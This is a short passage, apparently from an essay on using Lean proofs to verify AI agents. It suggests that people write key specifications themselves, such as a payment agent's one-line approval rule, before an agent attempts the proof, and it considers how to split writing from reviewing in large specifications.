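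Some Lean users already write their main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors are their own. The owner of the payment agent could do the same, because her approval rule fits on one line. She or an engineer she trusts could write it, along with the definitions of Executed and Approved, before any agent starts on the proof. For a specification of 26,000 lines, people would have to decide which parts to write themselves and which only to review.
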